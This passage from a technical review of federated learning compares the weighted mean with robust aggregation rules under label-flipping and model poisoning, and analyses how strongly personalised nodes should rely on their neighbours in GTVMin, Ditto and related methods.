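From these bounds, Peng and colleagues conclude that the weighted mean can do better than robust rules when the data are very heterogeneous and the global contamination rate is below the local one. Their evidence is weakest for the condition on contamination rates. On the two-castle graph, the global rate is 1/10 and the local rate is 1/9, so their squares differ by only 23%. The constants in the bounds matter far more, since the mean's upper bound is about $4\delta^2A^2$ and the lower bound for robust rules has a factor of 1/8. With $A=\xi$, the local rate would have to be 5.7 times the global rate for the bounds alone to guarantee the mean an advantage in the worst case.

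The networks in the proof also don't meet the condition, because the global rate is at least as high as the local rate in all of them. In one example, four of the eight nodes are poisoned, a global rate of 1/2, but each honest node has only two poisoned nodes in its neighbourhood of six, a local rate of 1/3.

The experiments on the two-castle graph are consistent with a small difference. Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression on digits and a larger neural network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-100, a collection of photos in 100 classes. When each node had its own classes, the weighted mean was among the best rules. FABA and IOS did best when the classes were partly mixed, and all rules did well when the data were divided at random.

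On a third dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, the weighted mean came second to RFA, a rule based on the geometric median, when each node had its own classes. It did worse than the robust rules when the data was more evenly mixed. With two or three poisoned nodes out of ten, or one out of 20 or 30, the weighted mean stayed among the top three when each node had its own classes.

The argument is stronger when the poisoned node is the only link between honest ones. Suppose ten nodes form a line and the fifth is poisoned. A perfect filter would separate the four honest nodes on one side from the five on the other, and neither side could learn the other's digits. With the weighted mean, the poisoned node's wrong labels do some harm, but the node still follows the protocol, so it averages what it receives and passes the result between the two sides.

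On a line of this kind, with separate classes at each node, the weighted mean was the most accurate rule. The trimmed mean, FABA, IOS, RFA and LFighter suffered severe losses. LFighter, a defence against label flipping, groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group. Peng and colleagues do not list the two clipping rules among those with severe losses, perhaps because clipping weakens the link through the poisoned node but does not remove it.

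The losses on the line are hard to translate into errors at individual nodes. If a filter separates the two sides, they can end up with different models, but the reported accuracy is for the average of those models, which no node uses.

The fan graph has sparse links between honest nodes and a local rate of 1/3. On this graph, the trimmed mean, FABA and IOS again lost much of their accuracy when each node had its own classes, and the weighted mean did best. When the data was divided randomly, IOS and some other robust rules beat the weighted mean. The poor results on separated classes therefore come from the combination of sparse links and differences in data between nodes.

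### Accuracy with and without poison

The server experiments of Peng and colleagues show how much of the mean's advantage is related to poisoning. They trained a small neural network on digits across ten nodes, one of them poisoned, and varied how evenly the data was mixed across the nodes and what share of its labels the poisoned node flipped. A mixing parameter of 5 gives the nodes fairly similar datasets, while 0.01 leaves most digits each almost entirely at a single node. The table shows selected accuracies in per cent.

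| Mixing parameter | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | 0% | 94.3 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| 0.03 | 80% | 91.6 | 86.8 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 78.7 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
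| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The mean was the most accurate rule in 21 of the 36 combinations tested, including six with no flipped labels. When the poisoned node flipped every label, the mean was the most accurate only at the most extreme separation, and at a mixing parameter of 0.1 it was 11 points behind LFighter.

Even where the mean came first under full flipping, the poison harmed it as much as the other rules. At a mixing parameter of 0.01, flipping all the labels lowered accuracy with the mean by 9.5 points, the same as with FABA and more than with LFighter (5.2) or the trimmed mean (7.5). The mean still gave the most accurate model because it was also ahead without the attack. If damage means the increase in error over a clean run, the mean was not more robust in this test.

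The softmax formula explains why the trimmed mean does so badly without poison. Suppose only one node has images of 3s. Pixel values are never negative, so that node raises the parameters for the label "3" and all the others lower them. A server that trims the largest value of each parameter always discards the increase. The model can still learn 3s by elimination, because the same node also lowers the parameters for every other label.

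Poisoning makes this worse. If one honest node has 7s and the poisoned node labels its 2s as 7, two nodes raise the parameters for "7". Trimming discards only the larger increase, so "7" becomes the only label whose parameters still get any increase.

Flipping more labels can also make an attack easier to stop. At a mixing parameter of 0.03, LFighter's accuracy was 83.1% with 80% of the labels flipped and 94.0% with all of them flipped. At 0.1, FABA's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 94.3% when the share of flipped labels rose from 60% to 80%. A completely mislabelled dataset probably stands out more from the honest ones, so an attacker who knows the rule might do more damage by leaving some labels correct. Peng and colleagues report one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so these gains need to be confirmed with repeated runs.

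### From the average model to one target

Neither paper reports the error at a chosen node. In the network experiments on the two-castle graph, the honest models ended up almost identical, so the average model is a good approximation of the target's model. But the target's validation data may be very different from the common test set.

A bound for the target follows from the definition of $\xi$:

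$$\|\nabla L_i(w)\| \le \|\nabla L(w)\| + \xi$$

When a tenth of the nodes are poisoned and $A=\xi$, the weighted mean's bound on the first term is about $0.2\,\xi$ after long training. The target's gradient could therefore be as large as $1.2\,\xi$, mostly because of differences between honest nodes. More heterogeneous data strengthens the case for the mean, but it also makes this bound a weaker limit on the error at any one node.

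In the test with one digit per node, a target that has to classify only its own digit doesn't need the network, because a model trained alone would always answer with that digit and be right. Sharing models helps only if the target must also classify digits that other nodes hold, as the common test set assumes. GTVMin with a moderate $\alpha$ would let the target keep its own model, but the theory covers only training in which the honest models converge.

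The choice of rule probably matters most to a target with unusual data. If other nodes keep discarding its model as an outlier, the shared model may never learn the classes that only the target has, even without an attack. A target whose data resemble those of most other honest nodes loses less from a robust rule and gains more from the removal of wrong labels.

An operator also has to decide whether an attacker would only change labels. In the server experiments, using a robust rule instead of the mean lowered accuracy by at most 17 points. In the BALANCE experiments, model poisoning under the plain mean left the worst honest node no better than random guessing. Unless something prevents compromised nodes from sending altered models, the mean is the riskier choice, even on very heterogeneous data.

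## How far a node should rely on others

The weighted mean and most robust rules are designed to produce one model that all honest nodes share. A node with its own model can also defend itself by giving other nodes' models less weight. Poisoned data then harms it less, but it also learns less from honest neighbours. In GTVMin, the coupling strength α controls both effects.

### Ten nodes, three of them shifted

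An invented example puts numbers on the trade-off. Ten nodes estimate the same quantity, each pair shares an edge of weight 1, and each model is a single number. The average of a node's own data, $y_i$, has sampling variance 1, so a node that trains alone has an expected squared error of 1. Its validation error is this plus the noise in the labels. Solving GTVMin, which means inverting $I + \alpha$ times the graph's Laplacian, gives

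$$w_i = \frac{(1+\alpha)\,y_i + \alpha\sum_{j\ne i} y_j}{1+10\alpha}$$

With α = 1, the target's own average has a weight of 2/11 and each of the other nine has 1/11. Without an attack, the error is (4 + 9)/121 = 13/121, or about 0.11. If an attacker shifts the averages of $k$ other nodes by $\delta$ in the same direction, it becomes

$$\frac{13}{121} + \left(\frac{k\delta}{11}\right)^2$$

With three shifted nodes, pooling beats training alone only when $\delta$ is below about 3.5. The table gives the target's expected squared error for $k = 3$.

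| Coupling strength α | No shift | δ = 1 | δ = 3 | δ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 7.55 |

The error is smallest at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{9}{(k\delta)^2}$$

so doubling either the number of shifted nodes or the size of the shift cuts the best coupling to a quarter. With this α, the error is $1 - 81/(90 + (k\delta)^2)$, which is always below 1. Some coupling therefore always helps here, but only if α suits the attack. If the node fixes α at 0.01 and the attacker then chooses a shift of 1,000, the error is about 745. A small fixed α reduces the harm without setting any upper limit on it.

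### Ditto, a personal model beside the shared one

An early test of personalisation as a defence came from Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*. Each device helps to train a shared model $w^*$ in the usual way and also trains a personal model $v_k$ by solving

$$\min_{v_k}\; F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v_k - w^*\|^2$$

where $F_k$ is the loss on its own data and λ has the role of α in GTVMin. The personal models have no effect on the shared one, so a device can change its λ without affecting anyone else.

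In the label-poisoning tests, the corrupted devices trained on random labels. The table shows the uncorrupted devices' average accuracy, in per cent, on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and handwritten characters (FEMNIST).

| Data and model | No attack | 20% corrupted | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing, shared | 91.1 | 89.7 | 85.5 | 75.3 |
| Clothing, trained alone | 87.6 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
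| Clothing, Ditto | 94.3 | 94.4 | 93.7 | 90.7 |
| Characters, shared | 80.4 | 77.3 | 72.7 | 57.4 |
| Characters, trained alone | 62.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 60.7 |
| Characters, Ditto | 83.4 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 67.2 |

With 80% of devices corrupted, the shared model did worse on average than training alone, but Ditto did better on average than both. Accuracy at that level of corruption varied between devices with a standard deviation of 10 to 13 points, so some devices may have gained nothing.

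Random labels are also a mild attack. In a two-class test on celebrity photos, half the devices flipped all their labels, which cut the shared model's accuracy from 91.1% to 53.8%. Under the same attack, Ditto reached 72.1% and training alone reached 68.2%. A method that pulls personal models towards their average, much as GTVMin does on a fully connected network, reached 72.5%. When half the devices in the clothing test sent enlarged malicious updates, Ditto lost its advantage over training alone (87.3% against 87.6%).

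Li and colleagues also derived the best λ for a simple problem in which each of $K$ devices estimates one number from $n$ data points:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{K}{K\tau^2 + \frac{K_a}{K-1}\left(\tau_a^2 - \tau^2\right)}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in each data point, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the honest devices' true values, and $K_a$ devices are malicious, with the larger variance $\tau_a^2$. The best λ falls as the number of malicious devices grows, but often very slowly. If half of 100 devices are malicious and their variance is ten times that of the honest devices, the best λ is only 4% lower than without an attack.

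It falls so slowly because the malicious values scatter around the same centre as the honest ones and largely cancel out. Attackers do more harm when they all shift their values in the same direction. In the ten-node example, three scattered shifts would allow a coupling three times as strong as three shifts in the same direction.

In the experiments, each device chose λ using its own validation data. Li and colleagues assumed that a device could tell when the attack was strong, and in that case it chose from smaller values. Devices with very few validation points used a fixed λ.

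### When full collaboration stops being best

Ditto's formula assumes plain averaging. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, studied a client that combines its own data with a robust estimate from the others. It minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_i(w) + \lambda\,L_{\mathcal C}(w)$$

where $L_{\mathcal C}$ is the average loss of the honest clients. λ now runs from 0 (training alone) to 1 (full collaboration). Since the client doesn't know who is honest, it can only approximate the second part with a rule such as the trimmed mean. The number κ measures how good the rule is: its squared distance from the honest average is at most κ times the honest clients' average squared spread. For good rules, κ is roughly proportional to the malicious share $f/n$.

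When clients estimate means, the bound on one client's error is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{v}{(1+\kappa)\,v + h_i + \kappa \bar h}$$

Here $v$ is essentially the sampling variance of a local mean, $h_i$ is the squared distance between the client's true mean and the honest average, and $\bar h$ is the average $h_i$. In the simulations, 600 clients had 20 noisy data points each. For a typical client, the formula gives a best λ of 0.74 without attackers and 0.67, 0.59 and 0.49 with 50, 100 and 150 attackers. Differences between honest clients therefore lower λ about as much as making a quarter of the clients malicious. With 150 attackers, the best λ halved the error compared with training alone.

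For classification with strongly convex losses, Allouah and colleagues bound the target's own excess loss on new data, the quantity that its validation error is meant to track. After long training, the bound is

$$\frac{5L\kappa G^2\lambda^2}{\mu^2} + 2\lambda\Phi + \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda^2}{R} + \left(1-\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{R}\right)^2}$$

The first term is the error caused by attackers. It grows with $G$, a limit on how much honest gradients differ. $L$ and $\mu$ are the largest and smallest curvature of the losses. The second term is the error from learning with honest clients whose data differ, and $\Phi$ measures that difference. The last term comes from having only $m$ data points at each of the $R = n-f$ honest clients, and it shrinks as λ grows. The factor β reflects the complexity of the model.

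Without constants and logarithms, the best level is

$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{\sqrt{D/m} - \Phi}{(f/n)\,G^2}$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $D$ measures model complexity. Full collaboration stops being best once $\sqrt{D/m}$ falls below $\Phi + (f/n)G^2$, and any collaboration stops being worthwhile once it falls below $\Phi$. A client with four times as much data has half the $\sqrt{D/m}$, so clients with plenty of data should be the first to reduce their reliance on others.

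Because the constants are missing, these thresholds are a guide to direction only. They are also pessimistic, because the $\Phi$ term in the bound grows linearly with λ, whereas the harm in the ten-node example grows with the square of the weight on other nodes. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) makes a related criticism of limits such as $G$, which is that researchers assume them in advance without linking them to sample size, label noise or differences between clients' models, making the guarantees conservative.

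In tests with 20 clients, full collaboration gave accuracies below 50% on the clients' own test data when nine clients were malicious. With three or six malicious clients and little local data, an intermediate λ did best. The malicious clients reversed their gradients, which is model poisoning. The method takes a lot of computation and communication because each client runs its own training and needs gradients from all the others in every round.

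Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, avoid the lasting error caused by differences between honest clients. Like Le and Moothedath, they combine the clients' backbones with a robust rule and keep the heads private. If one backbone suits every honest client, the remaining error shrinks with more training and more local data, even when the clients need different heads. This guarantee applies to the average over honest clients.

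### Poisoned data that imitates altered updates

A node might rely more on its neighbours if it knew that an attacker could alter only their data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, show that this knowledge can be worth very little. They consider systems in which each user has a personal model $\theta_n$ tied to a global model $\rho$ by a penalty:

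$$\min_{\rho,\,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N}\; \sum_n L_n(\theta_n) + \lambda\sum_n \|\rho - \theta_n\|_2^2$$

If an attacker can steer the global model to some target by sending false gradients that settle down over time, then a poisoned dataset exists that brings it as close to the same target as the attacker likes. The proof goes through three steps:

1. Take the gradient that the attacker's messages settle on.
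2. Find a fixed personal model that would produce the same gradient.
3. Build a dataset large enough that honest training at the attacker's node produces that model.

The same argument covers the other users' personal models, so it applies to a single target as well as to the global model.

The theorem needs convex losses, a constant step size and a property that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning. Under this property, a user with enough honest data gets the model those data support, whatever others send. This is good for honest users, but it also lets an attacker with enough data set their own model freely. Linear and logistic regression have the property when the loss is a sum over data points, so that larger datasets have more weight.

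Jung's GTVMin uses each node's average loss, so a node doesn't gain weight by adding data, and the theorem doesn't apply directly. But an attacker who can record any temperature doesn't need the extra weight. In the ten-node example with α = 1, shifting each of $k$ nodes' averages by $11s/k$ moves the target by exactly $s$. The limit that Peng and colleagues found for wrong class labels still holds, because in that setting the attacker can't change the features or add data.

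In an experiment with ten honest users, each with 6,000 handwritten digits, the attacker wanted every digit labelled one too high. About 2,000 crafted images were enough for the attack to work. The images lay close to the boundaries between classes, where each label has the most influence on the model. For linear regression, a single data point can be enough, but its features must grow with the number of users and its label with the square of that number, so a simple range check might catch it.

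Deep networks generally lack the property the theory requires. The theory can still apply to a final layer trained on fixed features, if the attacker can create inputs with the right features. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that keep changing to stay within a defence's threshold, because their gradients need not converge.

Under the result's conditions, known limits on defences also apply to data poisoning. When $F$ of $N$ users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee a global model closer to the average of the honest users' models than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest difference between those models. If three of ten users are malicious, that is 43% of the largest difference. If half or more are malicious, no guarantee of this kind is possible.

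The type of penalty also matters. The gradient attack used in the digit experiment succeeded when the penalty was the squared distance but failed when Farhadkhani and colleagues used the unsquared distance, which limits each user's pull to λ.

### Choosing neighbours one by one

A single α treats all neighbours alike. Kiselman and Levy (2026), in *SP-CACW*, instead compute a separate weight for each peer in order to reduce one target client's loss. If $b_i$ is the difference between peer $i$'s average gradient and the target's, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise in the peer's gradients, the best weight in a simplified analysis is

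$$p_i = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{t - c_1\|b_i\|^2}{2c_2\sigma_i^2}\right\}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the step size and the curvature of the loss, and $t$ makes the weights add up to one. Noisy peers get less weight, and peers whose gradients differ too much get none. The target starts with all the weight on itself and estimates $b_i$ from a running average of the differences it sees.

In one test, seven clients formed three groups that labelled the same digits differently, so labels from other groups looked flipped relative to the target's. The target reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% when trained only on its own data. A method that weights clients by the mix of classes in their data reached only 35.1%.

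Kiselman and Levy leave protection against malicious updates to future work. An attacker who controls the updates could first gain the target's trust, as in the attack on similarity weights that Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos described. Kiselman and Levy's method may work better against fixed poisoned data, but nobody has shown this for poisoned data that an attacker has computed.

Testing neighbours' models directly requires enough data to tell them apart. Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *SAGE*, let a node choose one neighbour per round by testing the candidates on its own held-out examples. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the best neighbour's expected loss is lower than the next one's by $g$, their rule is sure to reach a decision, with error probability $q$, once the number of examples exceeds

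$$\frac{8}{g^2}\log\frac{2dJ}{q}$$

for $d$ neighbours and $J$ looks at the data. With nine neighbours, five looks and a 5% error probability, a gap of 0.1 takes about 6,000 examples and a gap of 0.8 about 94. Gross poisoning is therefore fairly easy to find, while a node with enough data to spot subtle poisoning may hardly need its neighbours. The formula is cautious, since the proven minimum for a gap of 0.1 between two neighbours is only about 20 examples.

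In experiments with honest nodes, methods that always picked the neighbour with the best score did worse than a random choice in all twelve settings. SAGE matched random choice by falling back on it when the evidence was weak. This is risky under attack, because if three of nine neighbours are poisoned, a random choice picks a poisoned one a third of the time. A target that suspects an attack would do better to fall back on its own model.

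Choosing only similar neighbours can also split the network into isolated groups. In the simulations in *Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning* (2026), adding two random peers per node prevented this. Under attack, a node needs to limit the influence of these random peers, since they may be compromised.

### Setting α without knowing the corrupted share

A server that wants the average of honest models has to distinguish poison from honest differences. A node that wants a low error on its own data doesn't, because a misleading model harms it equally in both cases. In the ten-node example, the best α depends only on $k\delta$, and the node can estimate this product from the gap $D$ between its own average and the mean of the other nine. The expected value of $D^2$ is $10/9 + (k\delta/9)^2$, which leads to

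$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{9D^2 - 10}$$

when $D^2$ is above 10/9, and to full pooling otherwise. A gap of 3 gives α = 0.014. A larger shift now widens the gap and lowers α, so an attacker can't gain unlimited influence by exaggerating. With one parameter, the estimate is very noisy and the node will sometimes pool when it shouldn't. With many parameters, it can average $D^2$ over them.

For other models, the node can try several values of α, always including zero, and keep the one with the lowest loss on clean validation data. It can do this with the models its neighbours last sent, so they don't have to change anything. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the node compares five finished models on fresh validation points. With 1,000 points, the chosen model's expected loss is within 0.10 of the best candidate's with 95% probability, by a standard concentration bound. With 100 points,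 the margin is 0.33. Since one candidate comes from training alone, the same bound limits how much worse the node can do than training alone, however many neighbours are poisoned. Reusing the same validation points round after round weakens this guarantee.

*Whom to Trust?* (2025) instead adjusts how much each client relies on the others during training. Each client compares the loss on shared predictions with the loss on its own data and changes the weight given to the shared predictions accordingly. The method needs a public unlabelled dataset on which the clients can exchange predictions.

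If the node also uses a robust rule, it may have to guess how many neighbours are malicious. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, show that guessing too low can be arbitrarily bad. If the rule allows for $\hat f$ malicious clients and there are really $f$, its κ can't be guaranteed below

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

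With ten clients and one attacker, this minimum is 0.125 if the node guesses the number of attackers correctly and 0.8 if it guesses four. Guessing high is still safer, and the node can offset some of the disadvantage by relying less on the result. In Allouah and colleagues' bound for classification, halving λ cuts the attackers' term to a quarter of its size.

Choosing α by validation error protects only against harm that shows up in that error. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, planted a backdoor that hid engine faults when certain sensor values appeared. It worked 94.9% of the time under plain averaging, while accuracy on clean data barely changed. Private final layers alone gave no protection, because the backdoor was in the shared layers. Combining private layers with Krum cut the success rate to 2.8% and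 slightly lowered accuracy.
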